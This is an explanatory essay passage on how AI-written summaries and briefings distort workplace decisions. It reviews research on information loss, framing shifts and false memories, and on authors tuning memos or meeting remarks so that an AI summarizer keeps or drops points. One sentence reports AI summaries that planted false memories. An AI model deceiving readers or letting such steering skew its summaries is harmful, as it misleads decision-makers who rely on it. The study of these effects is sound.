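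The consultation study found no effect of order in the two models it tested for this. This may be because the studies measured success differently. If 100 people oppose tariffs for the same reason, a consultation summary can skip most of them and still represent them all, but a debate summary that skips a speaker scores badly even if someone else made the same point. The finance department's situation is closer to the debates, because nobody else in the company has written about the loan.

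If the AI reader summarized the two supplier documents separately before combining them, finance would have one of two summaries instead of one page in 41. But the extra round of summarizing would be another chance to lose the reason for the objection.

### Summaries of summaries

An executive's briefing is often summarized again. She might use it in her weekly report, which an AI condenses for the chief executive. The chief executive's own report then becomes a line in the board papers. An early study, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), had models translate texts back and forth between languages and found that the information became more distorted as the chain of translations grew longer.

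Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed an invented news story through chains of 100 steps. At each step, Gemini 3 Flash received the previous version and had to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The story was about a city's plan to renovate three libraries, and it included a dissent from a councilman who had voted against the plan. He expected the budget to grow and pointed to a parks project that had gone 40% over budget.

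On average, 8.8 of the story's 26 tracked details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain. Hedges, claims, quotations and percentages disappeared fastest, with half of each gone in one to three steps, and such details made up much of the councilman's case. An office could plausibly summarize a document three times, though not 100.

Another text gave three perspectives on how organizations should use personal data. The final versions in the chains kept an average of 0.91 of the three. Only 59% of them still mentioned that the choice involved trade-offs. Many presented the disagreement between people as a framework of factors to consider.

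Summaries also kept less of an argument when it competed with others. In a text about new housing, an environmental argument kept 34% of its content when it appeared alone but 14% when it appeared with three others. Whether an argument was for or against the proposal made little difference. The researchers compared arguments that people find strong with valid ones that come to mind less easily, often because they depend on a longer chain of reasoning. Finance's objection also has several steps: the loan falls due, Supplier A can't repay it, production stops and the motors don't arrive.

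But the chains also evened out how confident the texts sounded. Ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absolutely certain, started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all were close to 4.4. An operations memo that overstated its case would therefore become less assertive, while a cautious warning from finance, if it survived, might become firmer.

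Repetition alone doesn't have to destroy information. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, asked models to pass on a complete brief of 12 facts. After six steps, a strong model still had at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested, and all of them when told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. A much smaller model kept only 61% to 82%. The strong model was asked to copy, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara's instruction made the model choose what was important at every step, a choice that a briefing also requires.

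Once an error enters a chain, it tends to stay. Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains, and three steps later the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message could have revealed the mistake, so only a check against the original would have caught it.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the damage done by summarizing once from the damage done by summarizing repeatedly. Models played small text-based games whose rules they had to discover. In one version, eight agents played one round each, and each passed the next a note of at most 300 characters, based on its own round and the note it had received. In another, the writer of each note could also read the full record of all earlier rounds, but the length limit was the same.

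All six models learned less through the chain of notes than when a single agent played all eight rounds and remembered everything. Liu then studied three of the models, each on the ten games where it had lost the most. For the two strongest, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, access to the full record recovered 70% and 82% of the loss. Longer notes also helped, but asking for a revised note or a structured list of findings made little difference. The effect may be larger or smaller for office documents, because the agents in these games had to work out the rules themselves.

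Liu's explanation is that some observations become meaningful only next to later ones, and a writer who can't yet see their importance leaves them out. Suppose one motor a month fails in the hot test chamber for six months. Each monthly summary might reasonably skip that month's single failure. If the AI reader writes each new summary from the last one, it will never have all six failures in its input at once.

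*ConCise* (2026) gives a formal reason for this, using a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let *Z* be a fact from an early document and *S*ₜ the summary after *t* rewrites. The mutual information *I*(*Z*; *S*ₜ) measures how much the summary reveals about the fact. If later documents don't repeat the fact, then

*I*(*Z*; *S*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *S*ₜ)

A rewritten summary can therefore lose information about the loan but can't regain it, unless the software goes back to the finance note.

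Some AI assistants work from running summaries of this kind. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such assistants remember facts over 50 sessions of simulated work. Assistants that kept rewriting a summary had lost between 22% and 88% of the facts by the end, depending on the model. When models managed their own notes, GPT-4o mini lost 76% of the facts but Claude Haiku 5.5 lost only 1%, so rewriting doesn't always lose this much information.

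Systems that stored the original text kept all of it, but they didn't always find the right passage. As similar entries accumulated, two systems that searched the original passages became 20 to 37 percentage points less accurate on facts they still stored. In one test, the assistant rarely replied that it didn't know the answer and increasingly gave one that belonged to someone else. Keeping the finance note on file would prevent its permanent loss, but the search would still have to find it among all the documents from operations.

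### What this means for the finance note

No study has tested two conflicting memos from the same company, so we can only predict what would happen to the finance note. The briefing will probably keep the recommendation to choose Supplier A, because it is the headline of the longer document and makes sense on its own in one sentence. The briefing may also mention that finance prefers Supplier B. The loan is more likely to be left out, because it qualifies someone else's recommendation and appears in only one place.

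A second summary could weaken the objection further. "Finance prefers Supplier B because Supplier A has a large loan due next year" might become "finance has raised some concerns", and the board might read only that management chose Supplier A after a review. Each version would be true, but a director reading the last one could not tell whether finance's concern was minor or was about whether the supplier would survive.

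Whether authors gain or lose therefore depends partly on their role in a decision. Operations has the advantage because it is recommending something and finance is qualifying that recommendation. If finance had proposed Supplier B and operations had replied with a page of technical doubts, the briefing would be more likely to omit the doubts. An author who writes a balanced memo may also lose control of its message, since the briefing can turn a conditional recommendation into an unconditional one.

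Operations can gain this advantage without manipulating anyone. It may have stated its conclusion first because readers like that, and it may have reported every failed motor. The advantage comes from the summary's length limit and from what the model selects. It would be manipulation if the head of operations knew that the system tends to drop caveats and buried the failures among them to keep them from the executive.

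The briefing could be identical in both cases, so a missing caveat is not evidence of bad faith. To find out what happened, someone would have to open the memo and see how clearly it reported the failures. Even then they might not be able to tell, because the writer could have put a caveat on page 31 to hide it or because the test results belong there.

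## What decision-makers do with a summary

The research on decision flips used language models in place of the people who read summaries. The closest experiments on human readers involved shoppers, people who had watched a video of a road accident, and people with medical training, so applying the results to the supplier decision takes some guesswork.

### When a summary changes the tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often AI summaries change the tone of their source, and whether this affects what people buy. They had six models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o mini then labelled every source and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. For *n* summaries,

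framing-change rate = (number of summaries whose label differs from the source's) / *n*

The average rate was 26.42%, with about 30% for interviews and 22% for reviews. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered four models, the average was 21.86%. The two models added later, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, each changed the tone of more than 40% of the interviews. None of the six was a leading model even in 2025.

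Some of the recorded changes may be labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, Alessa and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini matched the tone implied by the reviewer's star rating 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, it would record a change in about 15% of unchanged cases. The errors probably aren't independent, because the summary of a hard-to-classify review is likely to be hard to classify too, but the true rate of change could still be below 26%.

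The study also had no human summarizers for comparison, which a peer reviewer objected to. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they couldn't say whether models distort tone more than people do. A junior aide might change a memo's tone as often as a model does.

Most of the changes were mild. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes a tablet review that opens with praise, turns to complaints about storage and battery life, and ends with the reviewer returning the tablet. The summary presented the faults as minor drawbacks to weigh against the tablet's strengths. ScienceBlog says models tend to make summaries more positive, but the detailed figures for the first four models don't show a consistent shift in that direction. For product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Operations therefore can't count on a summary to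 make an enthusiastic memo sound even better.

For the purchase experiment, the researchers recruited 70 people online and had them choose between manufacturers of products such as kettles and video doorbells. Participants read either original reviews that were neutral or negative, or AI summaries that had turned such reviews positive. They chose the product 83.7% of the time after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading an original review, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. After reading a summary, they were also willing to pay 4.5% more for it. The paper's abstract says people were "32% more likely" to buy, but that figure is the rounded difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is 60%.

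This result shows what a badly distorted summary can do, but it is weak evidence about typical ones. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers chose examples with extreme changes. For the first four models, only about 4% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If each of those raised purchases by 31 points, the average effect over all summaries would be a little over one point, and other summaries would have the opposite effect. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate tone, because a summary is shorter than a review and omits some details.

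An average distortion rate is little comfort to an executive choosing one supplier, because her own briefing may be distorted. A simple instruction to the model wouldn't help her much either. Telling Llama 3 8B to preserve the tone and cover the whole text lowered its framing-change rate on interviews only from 21.9% to 21.0%. None of the 18 remedies tested worked for every model.

### When a summary contradicts the reader's memory

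An executive may know things that aren't in the briefing. If she visited Supplier A's factory and saw idle machines, she might object when the briefing says it is running at full capacity. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested how well people's memory of an event holds up against a summary that gets it wrong.

The study first tested the quality of the summaries. It used two short, nearly identical animated clips of a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction, one with a stop sign and the other with a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral and to write at least 300 words. Of the 20 summaries, 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The summaries left out 51.6% of the central details on average, and 60% of the summaries added things that weren't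 in the clip. Two clips and one prompt can't establish a general error rate, and describing a video is a different task from condensing a memo.

In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips. One or two days later, they read a summary and took a test of 12 two-choice questions. The important question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Among people whose summary named the right sign, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one, which is slightly worse than guessing. Almost all participants (96.6%) remembered whether it was day or night, so they had not forgotten the whole clip.

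As SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) points out, the researchers created the wrong summaries in this experiment by swapping the signs in AI-written text. The experiment therefore shows the effect of one plausible false detail, not whether people would forget the collision after reading a summary that left it out. The 39-point gap also combines the harm from a wrong summary with any help from a right one, which may have reminded people of a sign they had barely noticed. Some participants may have remembered the right sign but trusted the text more. Whether readers misremember or trust the text over their memory hardly matters for a decision, because they act on the summary either way.

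The memory effect was just as strong when participants knew the text came from an AI, regardless of how much they trusted AI or how familiar they were with it, according to the Taiwanese news service SUN MEDIA (2026). Labelling a briefing as AI-generated may therefore do little to protect an executive's memory.

The experiment closely follows one that the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues published in 1978, which used slides of a similar accident and misleading text written by a person. According to SmarterArticles, the misleading information had more effect when it was presented just before the memory test than right after the slides. If this carries over to offices, a briefing the executive reads minutes before she decides could displace more of what she saw at the factory than one she read on the way home.

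She might remember the idle machines better than someone watching a video for a study remembers a road sign, because the machines would matter more to her. But the effect also occurs with text. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* describes an earlier study in which dishonest AI summaries gave people false memories of a story they had read. An executive who read the finance note last month and reads an inaccurate briefing today could misremember the note in the same way.

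### When accurate advice leads people astray

A reader can also make a bad decision when everything in the text is true. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines this problem formally. Let *R*\* be the average payoff a perfectly rational reader would get from the AI's information, and let *R* be the average payoff real readers get from it. *Rhetorical misalignment* occurs when the way the AI presents the information makes *R* smaller than *R*\*, and the loss is *R*\* − *R*. For example, a doctor might choose a treatment when a summary stresses the patients who improve, but reject it when the summary stresses those who have side effects.

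In one of two tests for such losses, 162 participants who reported medical training or clinical experience gave 939 answers to questions from the US medical licensing exam. They answered each question alone, then read an analysis by one of eight models and could change their answer. On average across the models, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases. The figure was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.4% for GPT-5.1 and 6.6% for a small open-weight model.

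Participants' explanations suggest that wording played a part. One question concerned a patient with earwax who reported hearing well. A participant gave up a correct answer because the analysis said the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. In 58.9% of the classified explanations, people said they had deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source.

But the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of content. The models chose the wrong answer in 35% of cases, so some participants were simply following bad advice.

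To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues then prompted language models to act as decision-makers, either rational or with a particular bias, and gave both kinds the same information in different words. The two kinds still disagreed, which suggests that wording alone can matter. The experiment can't show how often wording would mislead an executive, because the biased models had been told to be biased.

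### How often people open the source

Opening the finance note would protect an executive against most of these problems. There is little evidence on how often professionals open the document behind a summary. Fresh's survey of how employees read company messages is the closest in subject, but it relies on self-reported habits.

Decision-makers' own accounts of how they use summaries may be unreliable. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of people given both user reviews and an AI summary, participants mostly said they were sceptical of the summary and ranked its influence below that of the reviews. Yet the summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as they ranked it first. Some were influenced by summaries they had marked as unhelpful. The study suggests that warnings to distrust AI might not help such readers, because they already distrust it and don't notice its effect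 on them. An executive could likewise sincerely report that she relies mainly on the original documents when the summary has influenced her more.

Alessa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Choi and others in which experts accepted AI models' suggestions with little revision. That finding doesn't show whether the experts checked the suggestions first, since a person who checks a good suggestion also leaves it unchanged.

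A company could learn more from its own software by recording when someone follows a link from a briefing to a source. A low rate wouldn't be alarming in itself, because an executive who opens one document in 20 may be using her time well if she opens the one that matters. But she chooses which to open based partly on the briefing, which may omit the finance department's objection.

### Approving a choice without controlling it

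The executive's signature shows that she accepted Supplier A, but not that she would have turned down Supplier B. Suppose a different model would have recommended Supplier B from the same two documents, and she would have signed that briefing too. Then her judgment made no difference to the outcome, which depended on which model the IT team had installed and how the two departments had written their documents.

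To control the choice, an executive needs to recognize a bad recommendation, which takes some knowledge or opinion that didn't come from the briefing. The participants in the medical experiment had this because they answered each question before they saw the AI's analysis. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own about 90% of the time. An executive who hasn't read either document has no first answer to compare with the recommendation.

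Her past decisions wouldn't settle the matter. If she approved 48 of the last 50 recommendations, they may have been good, or she may have approved whatever she was given. She may have refused the other two because the briefings themselves mentioned serious problems, in which case the text still determined what she did.

She may also wrongly believe that she weighed the case herself, like the participants who underrated the summary's influence. If she visited the factory and later read an inaccurate briefing, she may even falsely remember seeing things that support the recommendation.

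### When an imperfect summary is better than none

Much of this evidence compares a summary with the full source. The fair comparison is with what the reader would have done without the summary, and an executive with 41 pages to read and no time might have read none of them.

Let *f* be her chance of choosing the right supplier after reading both documents, *s* her chance after reading only the briefing, and *g* her chance if she does neither and just skims the first page of the operations memo. Without an AI reader, she would read both documents with probability *r* and skim otherwise. The briefing improves her choice if

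*s* > *rf* + (1 − *r*)*g*

which, as long as *f* is greater than *g*, is the same as

*r* < (*s* − *g*) / (*f* − *g*)

With invented values of 0.90 for *f*, 0.75 for *s* and 0.65 for *g*, the limit is 40%, so she is better off with the briefing if she would otherwise have read the documents less than 40% of the time. If the briefing were a little worse, with *s* at 0.70, the limit would fall to 20%.

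An experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this more favourable view. Participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read the AI's analysis, and all eight models helped more often than they harmed. With GPT-5.1, people corrected a wrong answer in 25.6% of cases and abandoned a right one in 2.4%. However, participants had already read each question in full, so the AI's analysis supplemented their reading rather than replacing it.

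AI advice can also correct errors that people make on their own. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 adults in the UK and US on four scenarios, each designed to provoke a known bias. One was the sunk-cost effect, which might lead an executive to stick with Supplier A because the company has already paid for the motor tests. Some participants had no AI. Others saw its advice automatically, had to click for it, or received advice that encouraged them to reflect. The AI could reduce bias, depending on its design and the bias involved. The experiment tested advice on short scenarios, so it is better evidence about AI advice in general than about summaries of long documents.

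A briefing can improve decisions on average and still shift power. If it is right 75% of the time and nearly all its errors favour Supplier A, the company may gain while operations gets its way more often than it should. But operations also wrote the page that the executive would have skimmed without the briefing. The briefing adds to operations' power only if it is more slanted towards Supplier A than that page was. Even a poor summary could reduce that power by mentioning that finance prefers Supplier B, because the executive could then ask why.

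## How authors change their writing for an AI reader

So far, the operations and finance departments have written their documents for a person, and any advantage either gained in the briefing was accidental. Once they know an AI will read the documents first, they can write for the AI. The best evidence that authors do this comes from the stock market, where investors used software to process company reports long before modern chatbots existed.

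### Company reports and a new word list

Public companies in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts them online. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed 324,607 reports filed up to 2016. They used the SEC's download logs to measure machine readership. They counted a download as a machine's if it came from a known web crawler or from an internet address that downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in one day. By this measure, machine downloads grew from about 361,000 in 2003 (39% of all downloads) to 165 million in 2016 (78%). Five of the ten heaviest machine downloaders were hedge funds known for computerized trading, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

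A company can't know in advance who will download its next report, so the researchers used downloads of the reports it had filed over roughly the previous year to estimate the machine readership it could expect.

Companies that expected more machine readers made their reports easier for software to process, for example by marking where tables begin and end. A rise of one standard deviation in expected machine readership was associated with a rise of 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Downloads by people were not associated with machine readability.

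Tone was harder to study, because a company with good news also writes more cheerfully. The researchers used a natural experiment, an outside event that changed which words software counted as negative. Programs often judged a report's tone by counting its negative words, usually with a general list from Harvard that included words such as "liability", which are neutral in finance. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list made for financial documents, which became the leading one for such software. If companies were writing for machines, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding words on the new list after 2011, but not words on the old one.

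In simplified form, the test was

*N* = β₁(*M* × *Post*) + β₂*M* + controls

Here *N* is the number of negative words per 100 words, *M* is expected machine readership, and *Post* is 1 after 2011 and 0 before. The controls include downloads by people, the company's size and profits, and lasting differences between companies or industries. The key coefficient, β₁, is the change in the link between expected machine readership and negative words once the new list existed.

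After 2011, use of words from the new list fell by a further 0.09 to 0.11 per 100 words at companies with machine readership one standard deviation higher. A 10,000-word report contained 163 of these negative words on average, so the drop amounts to about ten words. Use of words on the Harvard list showed no such drop. The third of reports with the most machine readers and the third with the fewest had similar trends in tone until 2011 and diverged afterwards.

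Another possible explanation is that widely read companies had better news after 2011, and the financial list detected it better than the general one. The trends were similar before 2011, even through the 2008 financial crisis, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The researchers also found that companies used some words less often. Use of "restatement", "misstatement", "declined", "late" and "alleged" fell by 10% to 35%, among the largest percentage drops. This count compares all reports before and after 2011, regardless of who read them, so calmer years after the crisis may explain part of the decline.

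Managers may also have changed their tone of voice. In recordings of 43,462 earnings calls, software rated managers as sounding more positive at companies with more machine readers, by 0.28 standard deviations for each standard deviation of machine readership. This evidence is weaker because there was no event like the new word list to help show whether machine readership caused the difference.

The 2023 version of *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, published in The Review of Financial Studies, added a test based on a second event, the 2018 release of BERT, an early Google language model that interprets words in context. The SEC had stopped publishing its logs in 2017, but this version also measured machine readership by the share of a company owned by investors equipped with AI. The BERT test also supported the conclusion that machine readers had led companies to tone down their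 reports. The effect was stronger in companies that needed outside finance and in those with a lower risk of lawsuits.

The research shows roughly how much authors adapt their writing to a machine reader, but it doesn't show that this fooled investors, who could have updated their software once they noticed the change.

### From public reports to internal memos

Avoiding particular words would probably achieve less with a current AI reader than with a program that counts words. If a company writes that it "revised last year's accounts" instead of "restated" them, the program misses the restatement, but a modern language model would usually detect it. An author who wants to influence a language model can gain more by changing the order of information, repeating points, and choosing between "191 ran" and "nine failed".

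In other ways, an internal author is better placed than a public company. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, and the published study found more adaptation where that risk was low. A memo about motors carries almost no such risk. The head of operations can also test his draft. Cao and colleagues cite reports that some companies already run draft disclosures through software, but a company can't try out a hedge fund's private model. The head of operations probably has the same assistant as the executive, so he can paste in his memo, ask for a half-page briefing, and keep changing the memo until the briefing no longer mentions the failed motors, without knowing why a change works. His test is imperfect because her assistant may have different instructions and, if the search finds it, will also have the finance note.

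But he will need the executive's trust again next year, and she can open his memo at any time. A fund that trades on thousands of reports has no comparable relationship with the people who write them.

Any advantage may also be temporary. Cao and colleagues point out that software trained on honest documents will misjudge authors who have learned to write for it, unless its designers anticipate the change. An executive who knows that operations writes for the AI can discount what operations emphasizes, much as she added three weeks to its delivery forecasts. Replacing the model would also make some of what operations has learned obsolete.

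### Speaking for the AI notetaker

In many companies an AI also writes the record of meetings, so people can shape an internal document by speaking. In *AI Summarization Optimization*, the security researchers Schneier and Evron (2025) describe people who speak in meetings more to get their points into the AI's notes than to persuade their colleagues. The title refers to shaping speech or writing so that an AI summarizer will include and stress it. Schneier and Evron compare this to search engine optimization, which means changing a web page so that it ranks higher in search results.

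One of their examples is "What matters here is the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun." In one short sentence, the speaker marks a point as important and signals to the notetaker what to play down. The table lists their main cues alongside the evidence from research described earlier.

| Cue | Why a summarizer might respond | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Key takeaway", "action item" | The phrases match headings that the tool has to fill | Plausible, but Schneier and Evron cite no test in meetings |
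| Speaking early or when the topic changes | Models often give too little weight to the middle of a text | Depended on the model in Cunningham and colleagues' parliamentary debates |
| Repeating a point | Repeated text can look like separate support | Schuster and colleagues found a strong effect, but with word-for-word copies of tables |
| "This, not that" | The contrast ranks two facts for the summarizer | Hwang and colleagues found that emphasis on values flipped decisions, but in written cases |

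Schneier and Evron say that research confirms the idea, but the research they cite covers news articles, the position of text in a transcript, and instructions embedded in ordinary content. They report no experiment that compared the notes when some participants used the cues and others didn't. They also don't estimate how many people do this, and they write about what will happen "if" the practice becomes common. Each part of the mechanism has some support, but the claim that people are already steering meeting records this way is conjecture.

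The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take the transcript of a real meeting, add "the key takeaway is" to one speaker's sentences without changing the facts, and have several AI notetakers summarize both versions. Summarizing each version several times would show how much of the difference was random. The experiment would test whether such phrases change the summaries, but not whether people use them or whether anyone later relies on the notes.

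A well-placed phrase could now have an effect before a meeting ends. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026) describes an assistant that joins a video call and produces documents and whiteboards while people talk. *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls* (Sugue, 2026) reports that it also writes notes and action items and stores them on a page that participants can revisit. If the head of operations says "action item: prepare the contract with Supplier A", a draft could exist while the finance director is still objecting. But the finance director can also see the draft and object to it immediately, which is harder with notes that arrive the next day.

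### The power of human note-takers

*AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics* (2025), a reply to Schneier and Evron, argues that whoever took and circulated the notes always controlled the account of a meeting. People also competed over the agenda, speaking time and the terms of the discussion. On this view, AI automates an old form of influence and makes it more technical, harder to see and easier to repeat in every meeting.

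Readers of Schneier's blog made similar points. One asked whether speakers hadn't always kept their statements short and repeated them so that people would remember. Another had spent years taking minutes at quarrelsome faculty meetings. At the end of each item, this note-taker announced the main points and actions for the minutes, and people rarely argued about them afterwards. The note-taker now uses an AI summary as a first draft but still states the points aloud, and restates them if most of the room disagrees.

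The reply is right that the power is old, but AI can change who holds it. A human note-taker is one person, whom everyone in the room can see and whose loyalties they may know. When software takes the notes instead, some of that person's power may pass to speakers who have worked out which phrases the software tends to keep, and some to whoever chose the software and the headings in its template. Finance's loan has an obvious place in the notes if one of those headings is "Risks", but not if the only headings are "Decisions" and "Action items".

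The faculty note-taker used much the same phrases that worry Schneier and Evron, but everyone heard them and could object. A speaker who uses them to influence the software relies on colleagues not to read the notes closely.

### What companies tell staff to do

Some advisers now tell companies to write for the AI first. Comms With AI's *Writing internal comms for AI* (2026) reports an interview with Luke Sinclair and Gemma Saint, whose firm, Signal Intent, sells help with AI to internal communications teams. They think the biggest risk is that an assistant will confidently present outdated information. They say most organizations keep several versions of the same policy and nobody deletes the old ones. The article recommends finding an owner for every policy page and writing those pages "for the summariser first", because most colleagues will read them through an AI. It also cites Fresh's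 survey, which found that 95% of employees trust AI summaries to catch the key points.

Most of this advice would also help human readers, since one current policy is better than four conflicting ones. But following it gives the page's owner more influence. When employees asked a colleague about a policy, they might hear about the exceptions people made in practice. If they all ask the same assistant, the owner's wording, including any mistakes, is likely to reach everyone.

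An outdated document can also direct work to the wrong person. O'Connor (2026), in *هل نريد حقاً أن تقف الآلات وراء ظهورنا في العمل؟*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times column, describes an employee at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A document several months old named him as a contact for branded merchandise, and AI agents kept sending him requests for T-shirts and mugs after his job had changed. Whoever wrote the document unintentionally influenced his working day.

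*Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (Irish Times, 2026) reported in November that staff at other companies are increasingly under pressure to communicate in ways that let AI collect the information. Anthropic is an extreme case. Its study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some employees have agents that monitor their email and turn messages into to-do lists. The wording of a request may therefore affect whether it reaches a colleague's list.

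The same study describes work done in direct messages and unrecorded meetings as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". Agents that have no record of this work can waste effort on plans people have already dropped. O'Connor describes a similar approach at the online shopping company Shopify, whose agent works with employees only in open channels. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, argues that people learn from watching one another use the agent.

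Anthropic sells the kind of system that benefits from such openness, and so do many of the companies that the investment firm a16z funds. a16z's *everything is recorded now* argues for recording meetings by default, with exceptions for sensitive matters such as legal advice, but concedes that people will be able to game the exceptions. If the appliance company exempted legal discussions, operations could invite a lawyer to any meeting whose record might embarrass it.

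Recording may also change what people say. An engineer who would say "I'm not sure about these motors" over coffee might say nothing when an AI notetaker is running. The newsletter Confluence (2026) advises against having AI record meetings for this reason, although it offers this only as professional judgment. O'Connor suspects the biggest drawback of working so openly is that many people won't like it. She cites research by Ethan Bernstein, who found that too much transparency in open workplaces made people restrain themselves and experiment less.

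O'Connor also sees a risk that private conversations will continue anyway. The AI's picture of the company would then differ more and more from what people there know, in ways that are hard to notice. This could be worse for an executive who relies on briefings than having few records, because a full file gives her less reason to suspect that something is missing and ask about it.

### Employees who keep knowledge to themselves

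Some employees have a stronger reason to stay silent, because an AI that learns from their work might later replace them. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarizes a March 2026 working paper on this by the economists Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li. Workers told the economists that they had a lot of valuable knowledge that isn't in any manual, such as judgment and an understanding of particular customers. The workers also believed they could control how much of it their employer saw, for instance by documenting less or avoiding monitored channels.

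In the experiment, 971 people from an online survey platform watched one of two videos. One explained that companies can train AI on records of what workers do, including the participants' own survey answers. The other was similar but didn't mention AI training. The researchers then offered each person a $10 bonus for permission to use their past survey data. Of those who saw the video about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. The group that saw the AI training video was also less willing to take part in future surveys at the same pay.

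People gave up real money by refusing, which is better evidence than a stated opinion. But survey answers aren't expertise that someone's career depends on, and it is easier to turn down a researcher's bonus than to refuse a manager. The result shows that knowing about AI training makes some people hold back, but not how much an engineer would leave out of a test log.

The paper's theory explains why a choice about sharing knowledge can make sense for each worker and still be costly for all of them together. In an invented example, two engineers each earn an extra £5,000 a year because they know how to tell a bad motor from a faulty test chamber. Once either of them writes the method down, an AI can apply it and both lose the extra pay. The company offers one engineer £6,000 a year to write it down. She accepts and is £1,000 a year better off, but her colleague loses £5,000. The company pays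 £6,000 a year and saves £10,000. If the two engineers had bargained together, they would have refused anything below £10,000.

The economists favour letting workers bargain collectively over their work data because, in their model, this leads workers to share their knowledge and gives them more of the gains. Without collective bargaining, workers in the model hold back knowledge, which leaves the company less productive and its AI less capable. Workers in the economists' survey, however, preferred to own and sell their data individually.

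Leaving information unwritten has a different drawback when the aim is to influence a decision. If the engineer never records that six of the nine failures came from one hot chamber, she may remain the only person who can interpret the tests. But that gives her influence over the choice of supplier only if the executive knows there is something to ask about. Otherwise the briefing will reflect what other departments wrote, and the engineer will have no say in the choice, even though she keeps her bargaining power.

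Operations, by contrast, withholds evidence against its own recommendation if it keeps the test log out of the company's files, and the omission makes its memo more persuasive. Both cases leave a gap in the files, so they look alike from the outside. A company that punished every gap would therefore also punish people who were protecting their jobs, and might teach them to write more without revealing more.

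### Clear writing and misleading emphasis

Writing for an AI reader isn't dishonest in itself. Cao and colleagues call the machine-friendly formatting they found "innocuous or even welcome" and worry only about changes in tone. The finance department could similarly improve its note by naming Supplier A in the sentence about the loan, so that the passage still makes sense when the software separates it from the rest. It could also put the reason before the preference: "Supplier A's loan falls due next March and exceeds its cash, so deliveries could stop during the contract. Finance therefore recommends Supplier B." An executive reading without AI would also find this version easier to follow.

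A rewrite's honesty is better judged by whether it brings the reader closer to the decision that all the evidence supports than by whether it helps the author's side. Good explanations are persuasive, so an honest rewrite can help the author's side too. The total variation distance, which Lee and colleagues used to compare decisions based on summaries with decisions based on sources, can measure how close the reader gets. In the earlier example, a reader of the full documents gave Supplier A a probability of 0.35, Supplier B 0.45, and a request for more information 0.20. The first row below repeats the earlier briefing, and the other two show what might happen after finance rewrites its note.

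| Finance's note | Supplier A | Supplier B | Ask for more | Distance from full reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| States the loan and its consequence clearly | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Says three times that Supplier A is close to collapse | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Both rewrites help finance and change the leading option from Supplier A to Supplier B. The clear version corrects the briefing's error, while the exaggerated one creates an error twice as large in the other direction. Someone who saw only the final choice couldn't tell which rewrite led to it.

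Anyone who opens the note can at least see an exaggeration like this, but emphasis can also mislead when every sentence is true. Operations might write, "The key result is that 191 motors ran without a fault, not the isolated failures in testing." The number is right, and "isolated" is arguably fair if the chamber was faulty. The sentence still steers the briefing away from whether anyone has checked the chamber, which the executive would want to ask.

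No company can calculate these distances for every memo, because someone would have to read all the documents first. An author can estimate them roughly by running a draft through the company's assistant and comparing the briefing with what they would tell the executive in person. An honest author could use this test to discover that the briefing leaves out the failed motors, but the head of operations could also use it to revise the memo until the briefing no longer mentions them.

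## Deliberate manipulation by insiders

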